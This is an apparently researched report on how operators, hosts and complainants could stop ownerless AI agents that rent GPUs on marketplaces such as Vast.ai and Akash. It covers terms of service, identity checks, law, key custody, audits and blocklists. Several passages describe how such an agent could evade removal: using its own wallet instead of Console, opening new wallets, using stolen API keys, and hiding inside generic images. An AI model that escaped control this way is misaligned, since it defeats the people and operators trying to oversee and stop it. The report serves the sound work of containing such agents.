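TensorDock's ban on scraping applies to any system, so many AI agents could easily break it by collecting information from websites. OctaSpace more broadly forbids tenants from putting the operators, hosts or other users in "legal, regulatory, or reputational jeopardy". That might cover even a harmless ownerless agent if it attracted enough bad publicity.

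Both operators also have grounds to remove an ownerless agent even if it has attacked nobody. OctaSpace requires every account-holder to be at least 18 and able to enter a binding contract. TensorDock's *Terms of Service (TOS)* (2024) set the same minimum age. The rule is obviously meant to exclude children, but software that opened an account for itself would break it too. Hosts and internet providers usually lack such a rule, so a complaint that an agent has no owner makes more sense to a marketplace operator than to them. The complainant would still have to persuade the operator that nobody was behind the account.

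OctaSpace may suspend a tenant immediately, without warning or a full investigation, for a serious breach or to protect the marketplace or its users. TensorDock claims full discretion to suspend or close an account or delete its data, even if the tenant broke the rules by accident. It promises advance notice only before deleting a server that is straining the infrastructure.

But neither operator accepts a duty to act. TensorDock reserves the right to investigate but is not obliged to, and OctaSpace reserves the right to leave a violation alone and still enforce the rule later.

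A legal threat may be more effective against Vast.ai than against OctaSpace. The *Data Processing Agreement* names Vast.ai Inc. as the party that contracts with customers, and the company accepts that US law applies to its website. OctaSpace claims to have no fixed headquarters, designates no court and defines itself as whoever operates its central functions "from time to time". It promises to comply with lawful requests from the authorities, but a complainant with a court order might struggle to work out whom to serve.

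### From a complaint to a stopped container

None of the four operators appears to publish its internal procedure for removing a tenant. Their tools and terms suggest that it would go roughly like this:

1. The complainant sends the operator the machine's IP address, the exact time of the incident and the records that show it.
2. The operator works out which account was renting the machine at that time, if necessary with the host's traffic records.
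3. A member of staff decides whether the tenant broke a rule, or whether to stop the container while investigating.
4. The operator saves the logs, stops the container and blocks the account from renting again.
5. The operator looks for other rentals by the same account, and for other accounts that may belong to the same tenant.
6. The tenant may learn the reason and appeal.

A complainant can easily start with the wrong channel. Vast.ai's vulnerability policy covers flaws in its own software and explicitly excludes customers' workloads. Its *Security FAQ* tells customers to contact support about suspicious activity on their own accounts, but doesn't explain how an outsider can report a tenant. The general support address is probably the best place to write. TensorDock has an email address for reporting violations and asks for a full explanation. OctaSpace accepts reports from third parties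 but lists only a general address.

Vast.ai's system can retrieve logs from both the container and the daemon, but staff have to save them before anyone deletes the instance.

A complainant should ask the company to block the tenant's account and stop the container. If the company only stops the container, the tenant can rent another machine. OctaSpace lists accounts and sessions separately among the things it may suspend, so blocking an account alone might not end a session that has already begun.

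Vast.ai has more information than any host for finding related accounts. According to *Vast.ai Documentation*, the company keeps a history of the IP addresses that have accessed an account. Customers can also create subaccounts and transfer credit to other accounts, which presumably leaves records that staff could follow. In its *Privacy Policy*, the company reserves the right to compare customers' personal details to find people using several identities, and it keeps a history of changes to those details in case it suspects fraud.

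OctaSpace bars anyone it has suspended from opening a new account under their own name, a false name or someone else's. TensorDock has a similar rule but exempts people who have its written consent. An operator can enforce such a rule only if it recognizes the returning tenant.

TensorDock's appeals process is a possible weak point. The company may reinstate a customer who fixes the problem and agrees to follow the rules. An ownerless agent could agree to this, but no person would be answerable for the promise. A complainant should ask TensorDock to require proof of a responsible person before it reinstates the account.

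### No published response times

None of the four operators appears to publish how many tenants it has suspended or how quickly it answers complaints. There also seems to be no well-documented case of one of them removing a tenant because an outsider complained. Such removals may happen without being publicized, since an operator has little reason to announce that it had an attacker as a customer.

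In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai promises continuous monitoring and "quick and effective responses" to security incidents, but gives no response time. It also claims six years without a major incident. The page is for customers worried about their own data and doesn't define "major", so the claim reveals little about attacks by tenants on outsiders.

The technical part of removal should be fast, so most of the delay would come from a person reading the complaint, checking it and deciding what to do. A small company may not read even a precise complaint overnight, so during an attack it makes sense to write to the host and its internet provider at the same time.

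### How much an operator knows about its tenants

To sign up for Vast.ai, a tenant only has to confirm an email address and add at least $5 in credit. The sign-up steps don't include an identity document. At $0.29 an hour, $5 would rent an RTX 4090 for about 17 hours, before charges for storage and data. The company may collect a name, postal address and telephone number, but customers don't have to provide them unless a feature requires it.

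Vast.ai vets its data-centre hosts more carefully, compiling documents on their ownership, identity and source of money. This makes commercial sense because customers want to know who is holding their data, but these checks don't identify the customers themselves.

A payment card provides some evidence of identity, since the bank that issued it should know the cardholder. Vast.ai passes card numbers directly to Stripe without storing them, so the police might have to ask Stripe or the bank for the name. A cryptocurrency payment may provide no name at all. OctaSpace tenants have to deposit the stablecoin USDC and promise to give accurate account details, but the terms don't describe a routine check of those details. TensorDock reserves the right to verify a customer's details before accepting an order and can refuse anyone, but it doesn't necessarily check everyone.

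Some conventional hosting companies ask for more. Latitude.sh's *verify account* requires a card, on which the company places a temporary $5 hold. The customer then either uploads a government-issued identity document or adds $100 in credit. New accounts on hourly plans also start with a $100 spending limit, which would pay for about 37 hours on one GPU at Akash's average H100 price. This limit restricts what an unknown tenant can do before someone takes a closer look, though it doesn't identify anybody.

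### What the law requires

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect the customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses, and identify the people who ultimately owned or controlled the account. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

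President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden ordered the reports on AI training in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own order stayed in force, but the department had not issued a final rule by late 2025. Unless it has issued one since, American marketplaces have no general duty to verify their tenants.

Some narrower duties do exist. American companies must not do business with people under US sanctions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer based in China, or certain other countries, is training an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These rules give a marketplace a reason to investigate a suspicious customer, but they don't require it to collect a passport from everyone who rents a GPU.

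The proposed rule would probably have covered Vast.ai, because it applied to services that let customers run their own software on someone else's computing power. It is much less clear who would have checked tenants' identities on Akash. An American host might have counted as a provider, but it usually knows only the tenant's wallet address.

India already requires what the United States proposed, and applies it to all customers. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the IP addresses they use, who owns the customer and why they are renting the service. Companies must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. An agent with no owner could hardly answer the ownership question truthfully. But a rule written for data centres and cloud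 companies is awkward to apply to a marketplace whose operator is abroad and whose Indian host has one GPU at home.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must let anyone report illegal content electronically, acknowledge the report if the person gives contact details, and tell them what it decided. It must decide in a timely way, but there is no fixed deadline. A complainant could use these rules to get an answer from a marketplace that serves Europeans, at least where the container holds something illegal, such as malware or stolen data. The Act is less useful for identifying tenants. Online marketplaces that serve consumers must verify the traders who sell through them, which on a GPU marketplace would mean some hosts, but they don't have to verify customers.

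Another EU law, the e-Evidence Regulation, which was due to apply from 18 August 2026, does set deadlines. It lets a court or prosecutor in one member state demand data directly from a service provider in another, and the provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The police could use it to get an account's payment details or IP addresses, but it doesn't require the provider to have verified them or to stop the container.

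### Could the company tell that nobody owns an account?

An operator has a better chance than a host of telling whether an account has a human owner, because it can see the account's whole history. It may know how the tenant signed up, where the logins came from, who paid, and whether anyone has ever written to support. A human owner would often show up in those records. But a legitimate business's automated account might also have one payment method, no support messages and no logins from a home connection.

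Identity checks don't reliably show whether a person is directing a workload. Someone could open an account with a genuine passport, start an agent that earns its own money, and then die or lose interest. The account would still have a verified name, but nobody would be directing the agent. The company is also likely to mistake a workload that someone is directing for an abandoned one, since a tenant who refuses to show a passport may just value their privacy.

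The account might also belong to an innocent customer. An agent could be using that customer's stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program act for a Vast.ai account. The operator would then find a real person with a real card who knew nothing about the rental. Asking the customer would probably expose the theft quickly, and cancelling the key would be fairer than closing the account.

An operator can make the tenant prove that someone is responsible for the account, which a host usually can't do. It could ask for an identity document and a signed statement from the person in charge, and suspend the account if neither arrived within, say, three days, without having to prove that the account had no owner. An exchange of emails would be poor proof, because an AI agent can answer emails.

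In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged one ownerless agent and 100 ordinary customers among 10,000 rentals. If the operator asked all 101 for proof and 95 of the ordinary customers supplied it in time, the operator would suspend only the agent and the other five customers. The chance that a suspended account belonged to the agent would rise from about 1% to about 17%. The five customers could get their accounts back by supplying proof late, although they might lose some work in the meantime.

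The check would fail if somebody lent the agent their identity. But if that person had signed a statement accepting responsibility, the operator would at least have someone to contact and, if necessary, sue.

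## Blocking access through the web front-end

People who don't want to handle cryptocurrency usually reach Akash through Console, a company-run website. Console helps them write and send the messages required by Akash's protocol, the rules the network's computers follow when they record deployments, bids and leases. The company can turn a customer away from Console but can't ban them from the network, because anyone who can send valid messages another way doesn't need the website.

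Whether turning a customer away also stops their container depends mainly on who holds the key to the tenant's wallet.

### Who holds the key on each route

Until spring 2026, Console served both customers who paid by card and those who connected their own wallets. Card customers accounted for over 85% of spending on Console, according to Akash Network's *Console Split*, so Akash moved wallet users to a separate program called Console Air. Tenants can also use `akt`, with their own key or through a Console account.

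| Route | Who holds the key | Who could refuse the tenant | Would refusal stop a running container? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console, with an account and a card | Console | Console's operator | Yes, if the operator also closes the deployment or stops funding it |
| Console Air | The tenant | Whoever hosts that copy of the program, often the tenant | No |
| `akt` with the tenant's own key | The tenant | The operator of the computer that relays the tenant's transactions | No |
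| `akt` with a Console account | Console | Console's operator | Yes, on the same conditions as for Console |

A Console customer never handles the wallet. According to Akash Network's *Getting Started*, a guide to using Console from other software, customers can't export the key or sign transactions of their own choosing. A program that rents GPUs through Console with an API key depends on the company as much as a person using the website does. A tenant who uses the command line may therefore still depend on Console.

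Console Air requires the tenant's own wallet to approve each transaction that creates, changes or closes a deployment, according to Akash Network's *Deploy with Console Air*. The program is open source, and tenants can run it on their own computers. Akash Network's audit guide also directs hosts to a public copy. The operator of that copy could block a visitor, but the visitor could then download the program and run it themselves.

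A tenant who uses `akt` with their own key still needs a node, a computer that passes transactions to the blockchain. The node's operator could refuse to relay the tenant's transactions, but the tenant could switch to another node.

The split cut one class of tenants, wallet users, off from Akash's main website. In *Introducing Console Air*, Beauchamp announced that they would lose access on 18 May 2026 and would need another tool to manage their deployments, leases and escrow accounts, which would themselves be unaffected.

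### Closing a Console customer's deployment

Console's operator can almost certainly close a customer's deployment without the customer's help. Its servers sign every transaction for the wallets it manages, according to Akash Network's *Akash Console Integration*. They also automatically close deployments that reach a running-time limit set by the customer.

Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash, appears to operate Console. A complainant who has found a suspicious lease on the ledger can send the company the tenant's wallet address and ask whether Console manages that wallet.

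If it does, Overclock Labs can do more than the host, because Console signs as the tenant. The company can close the whole deployment instead of just pausing it, even if it spans several hosts. A reclamation window shouldn't delay this, since it restricts only the host. The unspent deposit then goes back to a balance that the company controls.

Weaker measures could leave the container running for days. Console keeps about two days' cost in each deployment's escrow and tops it up while the account has credits, according to Akash Network's *How funding works*. For one H100 at $2.73 an hour, that is:

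$2.73 × 48 ≈ $131

If the company stopped the top-ups but left the deployment open, the container could run for about two more days. If it blocked only the customer's login, the container might run for much longer, because the top-ups are automatic and some customers let Console charge their card when credits run low. Akash Network doesn't explain what happens to deployments, top-ups or card charges when an account is suspended. A complainant should therefore ask the company to suspend the account, close every active deployment and revoke the account's API keys.

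Console also provides useful evidence because it records the file that lists a deployment's images and can issue the temporary credentials that open a container's logs and command line. Overclock Labs could probably inspect a container without the host's help, though it may need the customer's permission or a legal order.

It is less clear when the company would use these powers. The technical guides explain how a customer closes a deployment, but don't describe a procedure for closing one over abuse. Console's older list of reasons for a closed lease doesn't mention closures by Console. The company's right to suspend a customer depends on Console's terms of service, so a complainant should check the current version and quote the relevant rule.

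Trial customers on Console may be anonymous. Its funding guide offers free credits without a card, but Akash Network's *Getting Started* page requires one to verify identity and prevent abuse. The trial credit on that page is $1, which would pay for about 22 minutes on an H100.

### Homenode puts a company between home GPUs and the network

Overclock Labs has a second point of control in Homenode, a service for people who want to rent out a gaming GPU from home. Akash Network's *Akash HomeNode* describes a design in which the company runs the central machines of a Kubernetes cluster and home computers join it as workers. Tenants' rent goes first to a wallet that Overclock Labs initially owns. Presumably the same wallet bids for leases, in which case the company can close a lease on a home machine and the machine's owner can't.

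Overclock Labs' control plane assigns every workload that runs on Akash Homenode machines, according to Homenode's *How Earnings Work*. The company keeps 30% of the revenue, partly to pay for detectors meant to keep abusive workloads off the network. The document doesn't explain what the detectors look for.

The owner of a home GPU can still unplug it, but an outage of more than ten minutes ends the current earning period, and a period shorter than 12 hours earns nothing. Unplugging also may not stop the tenant's program, because Kubernetes could restart it on somebody else's GPU in the same cluster. Complaining to Overclock Labs makes more sense. Anyone tracing the program's traffic may end up at the company anyway, since in the original design all traffic to and from the containers passes through its machines.

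Akash Homenode's *Terms of Service* (2026) let Overclock Labs suspend a host's account without notice and for any reason. They also list an address for reporting violations. These terms bind the people who supply GPUs. They are good evidence that the company can drop a machine from Homenode, but they don't establish what a tenant may run.

Homenode may eventually include many of Akash's small hosts, because Akash Network tells GPU owners with fewer than 64 processor cores or less than 128 GiB of memory to join it instead of seeking their own audit. A tenant barred from Homenode could still accept a bid from any host outside it.

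### Uniswap's website and the exchange behind it

Uniswap is a protocol for exchanging cryptocurrency tokens, and a company called Uniswap Labs runs its main website. Uniswap Labs sets the website's fee, which has been zero since December 2025, while token holders vote on the protocol's separate fee.

In July 2021 Uniswap Labs removed more than 100 tokens from its website, including some that tracked the price of company shares. People could still trade the tokens through the protocol. In 2022 the company began blocking wallets that a screening firm had linked to crime or sanctions. Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how much either step reduced trading.

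The effect of a higher fee is better documented. In April 2024 Uniswap Labs raised its website fee from 0.15% to 0.25%, which added $1 to the cost of a $1,000 trade. The website's share of activity fell from 35.8% in March to 30% in April, according to The Block's *Uniswap frontend is feeling the pressure since fee hike*, and to 25.7% by July, according to Coinspeaker's *Uniswap Labs’ Cumulative Front-End Fees Soar Above $50M Mark*. DL News noted that traders could avoid the fee by using an aggregator, a service that searches several exchanges for the best price.

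The decline suggests that many users will change websites over a small inconvenience, though the fee may not explain all of it. These percentages count only trades made through front-ends, not those that software made directly with the protocol, so they can't show how much trading would continue if every website blocked access.

American authorities have treated a website's operator as responsible for some of what the site offers. In September 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined Uniswap Labs $175,000 because users could trade leveraged tokens issued by another firm through its website. But when buyers of fraudulent tokens sued Uniswap Labs, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. An operator therefore has some legal reason to remove a particular item from its website, but little reason to fear liability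 for everything on the protocol.

### Tornado Cash after the 2022 sanctions

Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum and other blockchains that pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to the depositor. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change it. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. The main websites went offline, but the program kept working.

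Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, measured use on Ethereum until the end of 2023:

| Average per week | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that transactions fell by more than 90% within a month on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as well as Ethereum. For Ethereum, the figures from Brownworth and colleagues are more reliable, because the paper's deposit figures are inconsistent. Its average of over 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions implies a total of more than 500,000 by then, but the paper's count is only about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025.

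The loss of the websites was only one possible cause of the 72% drop in transactions. Some large exchanges began blocking transactions with Tornado Cash at about the same time, and Cristodaro and colleagues add that wallet makers disabled access, firms that relay transactions refused to carry them, and well-known developers distanced themselves. American users also had to worry about prosecution. Neither study separates the effect of the website closures from these others.

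A minority of users kept using the program, which was still accessible through a command-line tool. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) counted 487 addresses that deposited about $62.6 million between 9 August and 1 October 2022. That averages roughly $128,500 per address, though a few very large deposits could account for much of the total. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest eventually held more than before the sanctions, so the service remained useful to those who stayed.

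Firms below the level of the website could also refuse to process transactions. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, stopped processing them after the sanctions. Ethereum then changed how it adds transactions, and specialist firms called builders began choosing most of them. Several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions after a federal court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. The transactions still went through, but two builders produced more than half of the blocks that contained any.

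In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because software that nobody could control was not property it could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, but Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rebound in the next three months. The developers remained in legal danger, and in August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

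### Would a website block stop an agent?

Tornado Cash is strong evidence that official pressure, including the loss of the websites, can drive most users away from a protocol that nobody can switch off. The same pressure would probably have less effect on an ownerless agent renting GPUs. Many people presumably left because they feared prosecution or the loss of an exchange account, but the authorities would have nobody to prosecute for an agent with no owner. An agent that already writes its own transactions also wouldn't need the website.

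A mixer also provides less privacy as people leave, because each deposit is mixed with fewer others. A GPU works just as well after other tenants leave, and may be cheaper to rent. The roughly 28% of transactions that survived on Ethereum are therefore a better guide to how such an agent would fare than the 72% that disappeared, though they were made by people with their own motives.

Some agents depend on a company or a person for access. Overclock Labs can take away both the container and the account of an agent that rents with a Console API key. A person can also let software deploy from their wallet and withdraw that permission at any time, according to Akash Network's *AuthZ & Fee Grants*. In that case, a complainant can approach the wallet's owner.

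How many rentals a block at Console could affect is unknown, because there seems to be no published figure for its share of Akash deployments. The 85% in Akash's proposal is the card customers' share of spending on Console, and leaves out everyone who rented by other means. Akash Network has published totals for the whole network, but they don't separate the routes:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
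| Deployments created | 553,848 | 3,135,110 |
| New leases | 123,342 | 126,025 |
| Deployments per lease | 4.5 | 24.9 |

Deployments grew almost sixfold while leases barely changed, so most deployments in 2025 can't have led to a rental. Some might have been automated requests, or created by people who just wanted to see prices. Console's share of deployments could therefore be very different from its share of running containers, and counting leases would be better. Overclock Labs could work out Console's share of leases by comparing the wallets it manages with the public ledger.

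Even that figure wouldn't show what share of ownerless agents Console could stop. Console is designed so that people don't have to hold their own key or pay in cryptocurrency, and software that already does both has little need for it. Console might therefore handle 80% of all leases but very few of those held by ownerless agents.

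## Host audits, signatures and tenant blocklists

An agent that writes its own transactions can rent on Akash without Console, but it still needs a host to bid on its order. Akash's audits and signatures help tenants decide which hosts to trust, but hosts have almost nothing comparable for judging tenants. A complainant can use the audits to reach a host, but an auditor who withdraws a signature only steers future tenants elsewhere and doesn't stop containers already running on the host's machine.

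### Who signs for a host

Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020), also known as AEP-9, introduced the audit system, which Akash completed in February 2021. The proposal responded to the difficulty of keeping bad actors out when any tenant with a valid key can rent from any host, but its mechanism filters only hosts. An auditor signs a statement about a host, called an audited attribute, and records it on the blockchain. If a tenant names an auditor in its order, only hosts with that auditor's signature can bid.

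Anyone can be an auditor. The idea comes from PGP, an encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys instead of relying on a central authority. A post in *Provider*, an old Akash forum thread, explained that anybody could sign any attribute for any host, and that Akash itself signed only its own machines at the time. A signature is therefore worth only as much as the signer's reputation. Overclock Labs and a firm called Moultrie Audits have signed hosts, according to Akash Network's *Provider Audit Working Group*.

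Older instructions from Akash Network give the address a tenant should name to get only hosts that Akash has signed. In the order file it looks like this:

```
signedBy:
  anyOf:
    - akash1365yvmc4s7awdyj3n2sav7xfx76adc6dnmlx63
```

If the tenant leaves these lines out, any suitable host can bid, with or without an auditor's signature, so auditors have no influence over that tenant.

### What the audit covers

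According to Akash Network, a host must rent its own machine to get the official badge. The host uses a second wallet to order a benchmark program, which tests the machine for about an hour, and accepts its own bid. Once the machine passes every test, the host posts the address of the results page on GitHub, and a reviewer compares the results with the host's published attributes.

| What the reviewer checks | Requirement |
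|---|---|
| Bandwidth | At least 500 Mbps in each direction |
| Capacity | At least 64 processor cores and 128 GiB of memory |
| Attributes | Complete, and consistent with the hardware |
| Contact | A working email address and an account on Akash's Discord server |
| Domain | One the host controls, without dynamic DNS |

Dynamic DNS keeps a domain name pointed at a connection whose IP address changes, as it does on many home connections. Excluding it gives audited hosts more stable web addresses, which should make them easier to trace. The contact requirement helps complainants even more. But the audit doesn't test how a host handles complaints about its tenants, or whether the host has any rules for them.

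A signature may also be old, and an email address that worked on the day of the audit may have gone unread for a year since. *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution*, an Akash Network proposal, acknowledged that manual checks were becoming difficult as the number of hosts grew. Murty (2024), in *Continuous Provider Audits*, proposed regular automated tests of hosts, but the proposal was still a draft at its last update in January 2025.

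An auditor can remove its signature from a host that ignores complaints about a tenant. The host can then no longer bid on orders that require the signature, but the tenant's lease stays open and the host is still paid from escrow, so it loses nothing until it next has a GPU to rent out. The threat of losing a signature might still persuade a host to act on complaints if most of its business comes from tenants who require one. There seems to be no published count of how many tenants do.

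### Five levels of trust under AEP-86

Under AEP-86, Akash Network would replace these signatures with five trust levels. Level 0 is the highest, and a host with no certificate is at Level 4. The table gives the main requirements each level adds and the suggested deadlines for answering messages.

| Level | What it adds | Critical incident | Standard inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Permissionless | Registration on the blockchain | No deadline | No deadline |
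| 3, Identified | Signed host software, a known operator and a checked contact | 72 hours | 7 days |
| 2, Verified | Tests of hardware, network and location; a deposit | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| 1, Established | 120 days' registration, regular performance tests and tests that tenants can't reach one another's data | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| 0, Trusted | An on-site audit and 180 days at Level 1 | 1 hour | 4 hours |

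The identity check could help a complainant who wants to send a legal notice. At Level 0 a host could prove its identity only with a business registration, while Level 3 would also accept control of a domain or a digital credential. But the auditor would keep the evidence off the blockchain, so the complainant might have to ask the auditor for the identity of the host's operator.

Token holders would approve each auditor by vote. An auditor would also have to deposit a bond, from 1,000 AKT to certify hosts at Level 3 up to 100,000 AKT for Level 0. The auditor would charge the host a fee and keep it even if it later revoked the certificate. That removes one reason to ignore a bad host, but an auditor might still hesitate to lose a paying customer.

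The rule for disagreements could discourage auditors from marking a host down. Suppose one auditor has certified a host at Level 1, and a second finds that the host never answers its messages and certifies it at Level 3. Because the two certificates are more than one level apart, the blockchain would cancel both and freeze both auditors' bonds until a vote settled the dispute or 90 days passed. The host would drop to Level 4 unless it had another valid certificate. The second auditor would be safer refusing to certify the host.

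Hosts would also put up a deposit of 50 AKT per GPU at Level 2 or 200 AKT per GPU at Level 0, plus smaller sums for processors, memory and storage. A host could lose some or all of its deposit for lying about its hardware or breaking its published service commitments, but the listed grounds do not include keeping an attacker as a tenant.

A host's level would matter only when it bids. If an auditor revoked a host's certificate, the host could no longer win orders that required that level, but its existing leases would continue. A host that stopped posting its daily hardware record to the blockchain would also keep its current tenants, but it could not win orders at Level 2 or above until it posted a new record.

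Tenants would have no trust levels, but they could demand hosts that offer encrypted execution, which would make it harder for those hosts to check complaints about their tenants.

### Is an abuse report a critical incident?

AEP-86 defines a critical incident as one that affects both service and "active tenant workloads or network security". Its examples are a machine going offline, lost data, a security breach and a network split. All of these could harm a host's tenants, but none is clearly a case of a tenant harming someone else.

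| What the complainant reports | Critical incident? |
|---|---|
| The container has broken out and is reading other tenants' files | Yes, because it is a security breach that affects tenants |
| Attacks from the container have put the host's shared IP address on blacklists, so other tenants can't reach some websites | Probably, because it interferes with their work |
| The container is attacking a stranger's server | Unclear |
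| The container belongs to an ownerless agent that pays its rent and attacks nobody | No |

Most complainants will care about the case of the stranger's server, where the answer depends on what "network security" means. If it includes the security of other people's networks, the report could qualify, though the attack would still have to count as affecting service. If it means only the Akash network, the host could treat the report as a standard inquiry, and a Level 3 host would have seven days to answer instead of 72 hours. The narrower reading seems more natural, since Akash wrote the system to reassure tenants. AEP-86 doesn't specify who decides if the host and the complainant disagree. A complainant who knows that the attack is also hurting the host's other tenants can make the report much harder to dismiss as routine by including that fact.

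Even a critical report would only entitle the complainant to a reply. To meet the deadline, a person at the host must give a "meaningful acknowledgement", which is an answer that shows awareness of the problem. An automatic reply doesn't count, but "we have seen your report and are looking into it" presumably would. A Level 0 host could send that within the hour and leave the container running for a month without missing this deadline.

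A host that missed the deadline could get a lower level at its next audit, or lose its certificate if it did so repeatedly, but the auditor has to know about it. Auditors would send test messages without warning and look at past reports from tenants, so they could easily miss a complaint from an outsider. The complainant should send the auditor a copy with the time of the original message.

The complainant would also need the host's contact address, which AEP-86 could make harder to find. Audited hosts now list an email address in their self-reported attributes, but those attributes would eventually disappear, and the new public records for certificates and hardware have no contact field. Akash could easily fix this by publishing the checked contact with the certificate.

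### Akash has not put AEP-86 into effect

Most of the software exists. Akash Network's *akash-network/node v3.0.0-a0* (2026), an early test release from 11 June, included the new certificates and the rule that rejects bids from hosts below the required level. Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026), a funding request for second-quarter work, listed 289.71 hours for AEP-86, billed at almost $44,000. It reported that two of the other projects had gone live in the Mainnet 18 upgrade, but did not report this for AEP-86. None of the five projects in the request was for vetting tenants.

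The next upgrade, Mainnet 19, doesn't appear to include host verification either. Akash Network's *Network Upgrades* scheduled the upgrade for 6 November 2026 and listed a module for using AKT on Solana and a repair to escrow payments, but not host verification. Mainnet 19 used version 2.2.0 of the software, whereas the test release was for version 3. In late November the manual audit was still the only way to get an official badge.

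The new checks would be switched off when the software was installed, and a vote would have to turn them on. Akash expected that to happen three to six months after installation. A host would need 180 continuous days at Level 1 before it could reach Level 0, and old audits would not count, so no host would face the one-hour deadline until at least 180 days after the first Level 1 certificate.

By then Akash may be on a different blockchain. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reported on 3 November that AKT holders had voted overwhelmingly to leave Akash's own chain for Solana. Overclock Labs wrote the AEP-86 module for Cosmos, the toolkit behind Akash's current chain, and Solana runs programs differently. Akash would probably have to rebuild the parts that run on the blockchain, and might change the rules at the same time, so complainants can't yet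 count on any of the deadlines in AEP-86.

### io.net and Vast.ai test machines too

io.net checks its suppliers' hardware every hour. It sends each machine a puzzle like those in cryptocurrency mining, which takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. It also confirms that the GPU has as much memory as the supplier claims. The work can keep a machine busy for up to 15 minutes in the hour. A machine that fails may lose its verified label and its rewards.

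The check shows whether a GPU is real and available, regardless of who the customer is or what they run. It can fail when another program is occupying the GPU's memory, so a failure might indicate a container that kept running after its rental ended. The supplier would still have to inspect the machine to identify the program.

Vast.ai verifies machines automatically, based on reliability, infrastructure, score on the DLPerf performance benchmark, and current supply and demand. A sound machine may remain unverified because Vast.ai has plenty like it. Data centres can apply for a separate status, which requires a minimum number of servers and an outside certificate such as ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. A complainant can reasonably expect a certified data centre to have someone responsible for security incidents, but a verified label on a home machine doesn't imply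 this.

### Refusing a wallet before the lease

An Akash host can refuse a tenant by not bidding on the tenant's orders. Every order carries the tenant's wallet address, and a commenter in *Praetor Funding Proposal*, a public GitHub discussion from 2023, pointed out that a host's pricing script could also apply a blocklist of wallets. The host would then not bid on orders from those wallets. This requires no vote or permission from the tenant, and a host that has just evicted a tenant should blocklist the tenant's wallet immediately.

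The Praetor team planned to put this option in a dashboard for hosts. Akash Network recorded a plan to finish the project in five months, but the funding's approval doesn't show that hosts got the feature. A complainant should ask the host whether its setup can do this.

A blocklist protects only the hosts that use it. Suppose ten hosts have the right hardware for an order, and each has a 90% chance of blocking the tenant's wallet. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them bids is:

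1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each host had a 99% chance of blocking the wallet, the tenant would still get a bid about 10% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that nearly every host would have to enforce a shared blocklist to keep a known wallet off the marketplace.

A new wallet makes the problem worse because it isn't on anyone's list. Creating one is free, and it isn't unusual for one operator to have two addresses, since Akash requires every host that wants an audit to use a second wallet. The new wallet needs money for a deposit. If that money comes directly from the blocked wallet, the transfer appears on the public ledger, and a host could add the new address to its list if it, or somebody helping it, is watching for such transfers.

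Sharing a blocklist also puts innocent tenants at risk, because one host's mistake could spread to all the others and a tenant might never learn why nobody was bidding. Each entry should at least include the evidence behind it, an expiry date and someone the tenant can appeal to. Akash's ledger can't supply that evidence because it has no reason code for abuse.

### A shared list of unwanted software

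In *Provider Content Moderation* (AEP-38), Murty (2024) also proposes that the community maintain a database of "known offensive applications by region", which each host could edit to suit its own policies. The stated purpose is to protect hosts and their brands. Organizing the list by region makes sense because a program that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another.

AEP-38 was still a draft when last updated in July 2025, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Akash Network's *AEP Purpose and Guidelines* requires a proposal of this kind to go through a "last call" before it becomes final. Meeting the date would therefore require rapid progress, though developers could release some of the tools before the proposal is final.

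The list, like the older script that closes leases by image name, would help only after the host had entered the lease. But if the host's software checked the list as soon as the manifest arrived, it could refuse to start the container. AEP-38 doesn't specify when the check would happen.

Like the script, the list would also be poor at catching agents installed inside a general-purpose image. Adding Automaton to it would catch any copy that ran under a recognizable name, but would also block users who closely supervise their Automaton agents.

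### Approving tenants in advance

With an allowlist, the host accepts only tenants or software that it, or someone it trusts, has already approved. The important difference from a blocklist is that a tenant allowlist excludes wallets nobody has seen before.

| List | When the host can apply it | What happens to a new wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked wallets | Before bidding | The host accepts it |
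| Approved wallets | Before bidding | The host refuses it until someone approves it |
| Blocked software | When the manifest arrives | The host accepts it unless the software is on the list |
| Approved software | When the manifest arrives | The host accepts it if the software is on the list |

The commenter who suggested using pricing scripts for blocklists also suggested a way to approve software earlier. A tenant would declare in its order that it wanted to run an image approved by an auditor, and some hosts would bid only on orders with that declaration. The host would still have to check the manifest against the declaration when the manifest arrived and whenever the tenant changed it. But a false declaration would give the host a clear reason to close the lease without working out what the program was doing. The approved images would have to be fairly specific, because approving a bare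 copy of Linux would let the tenant install almost anything.

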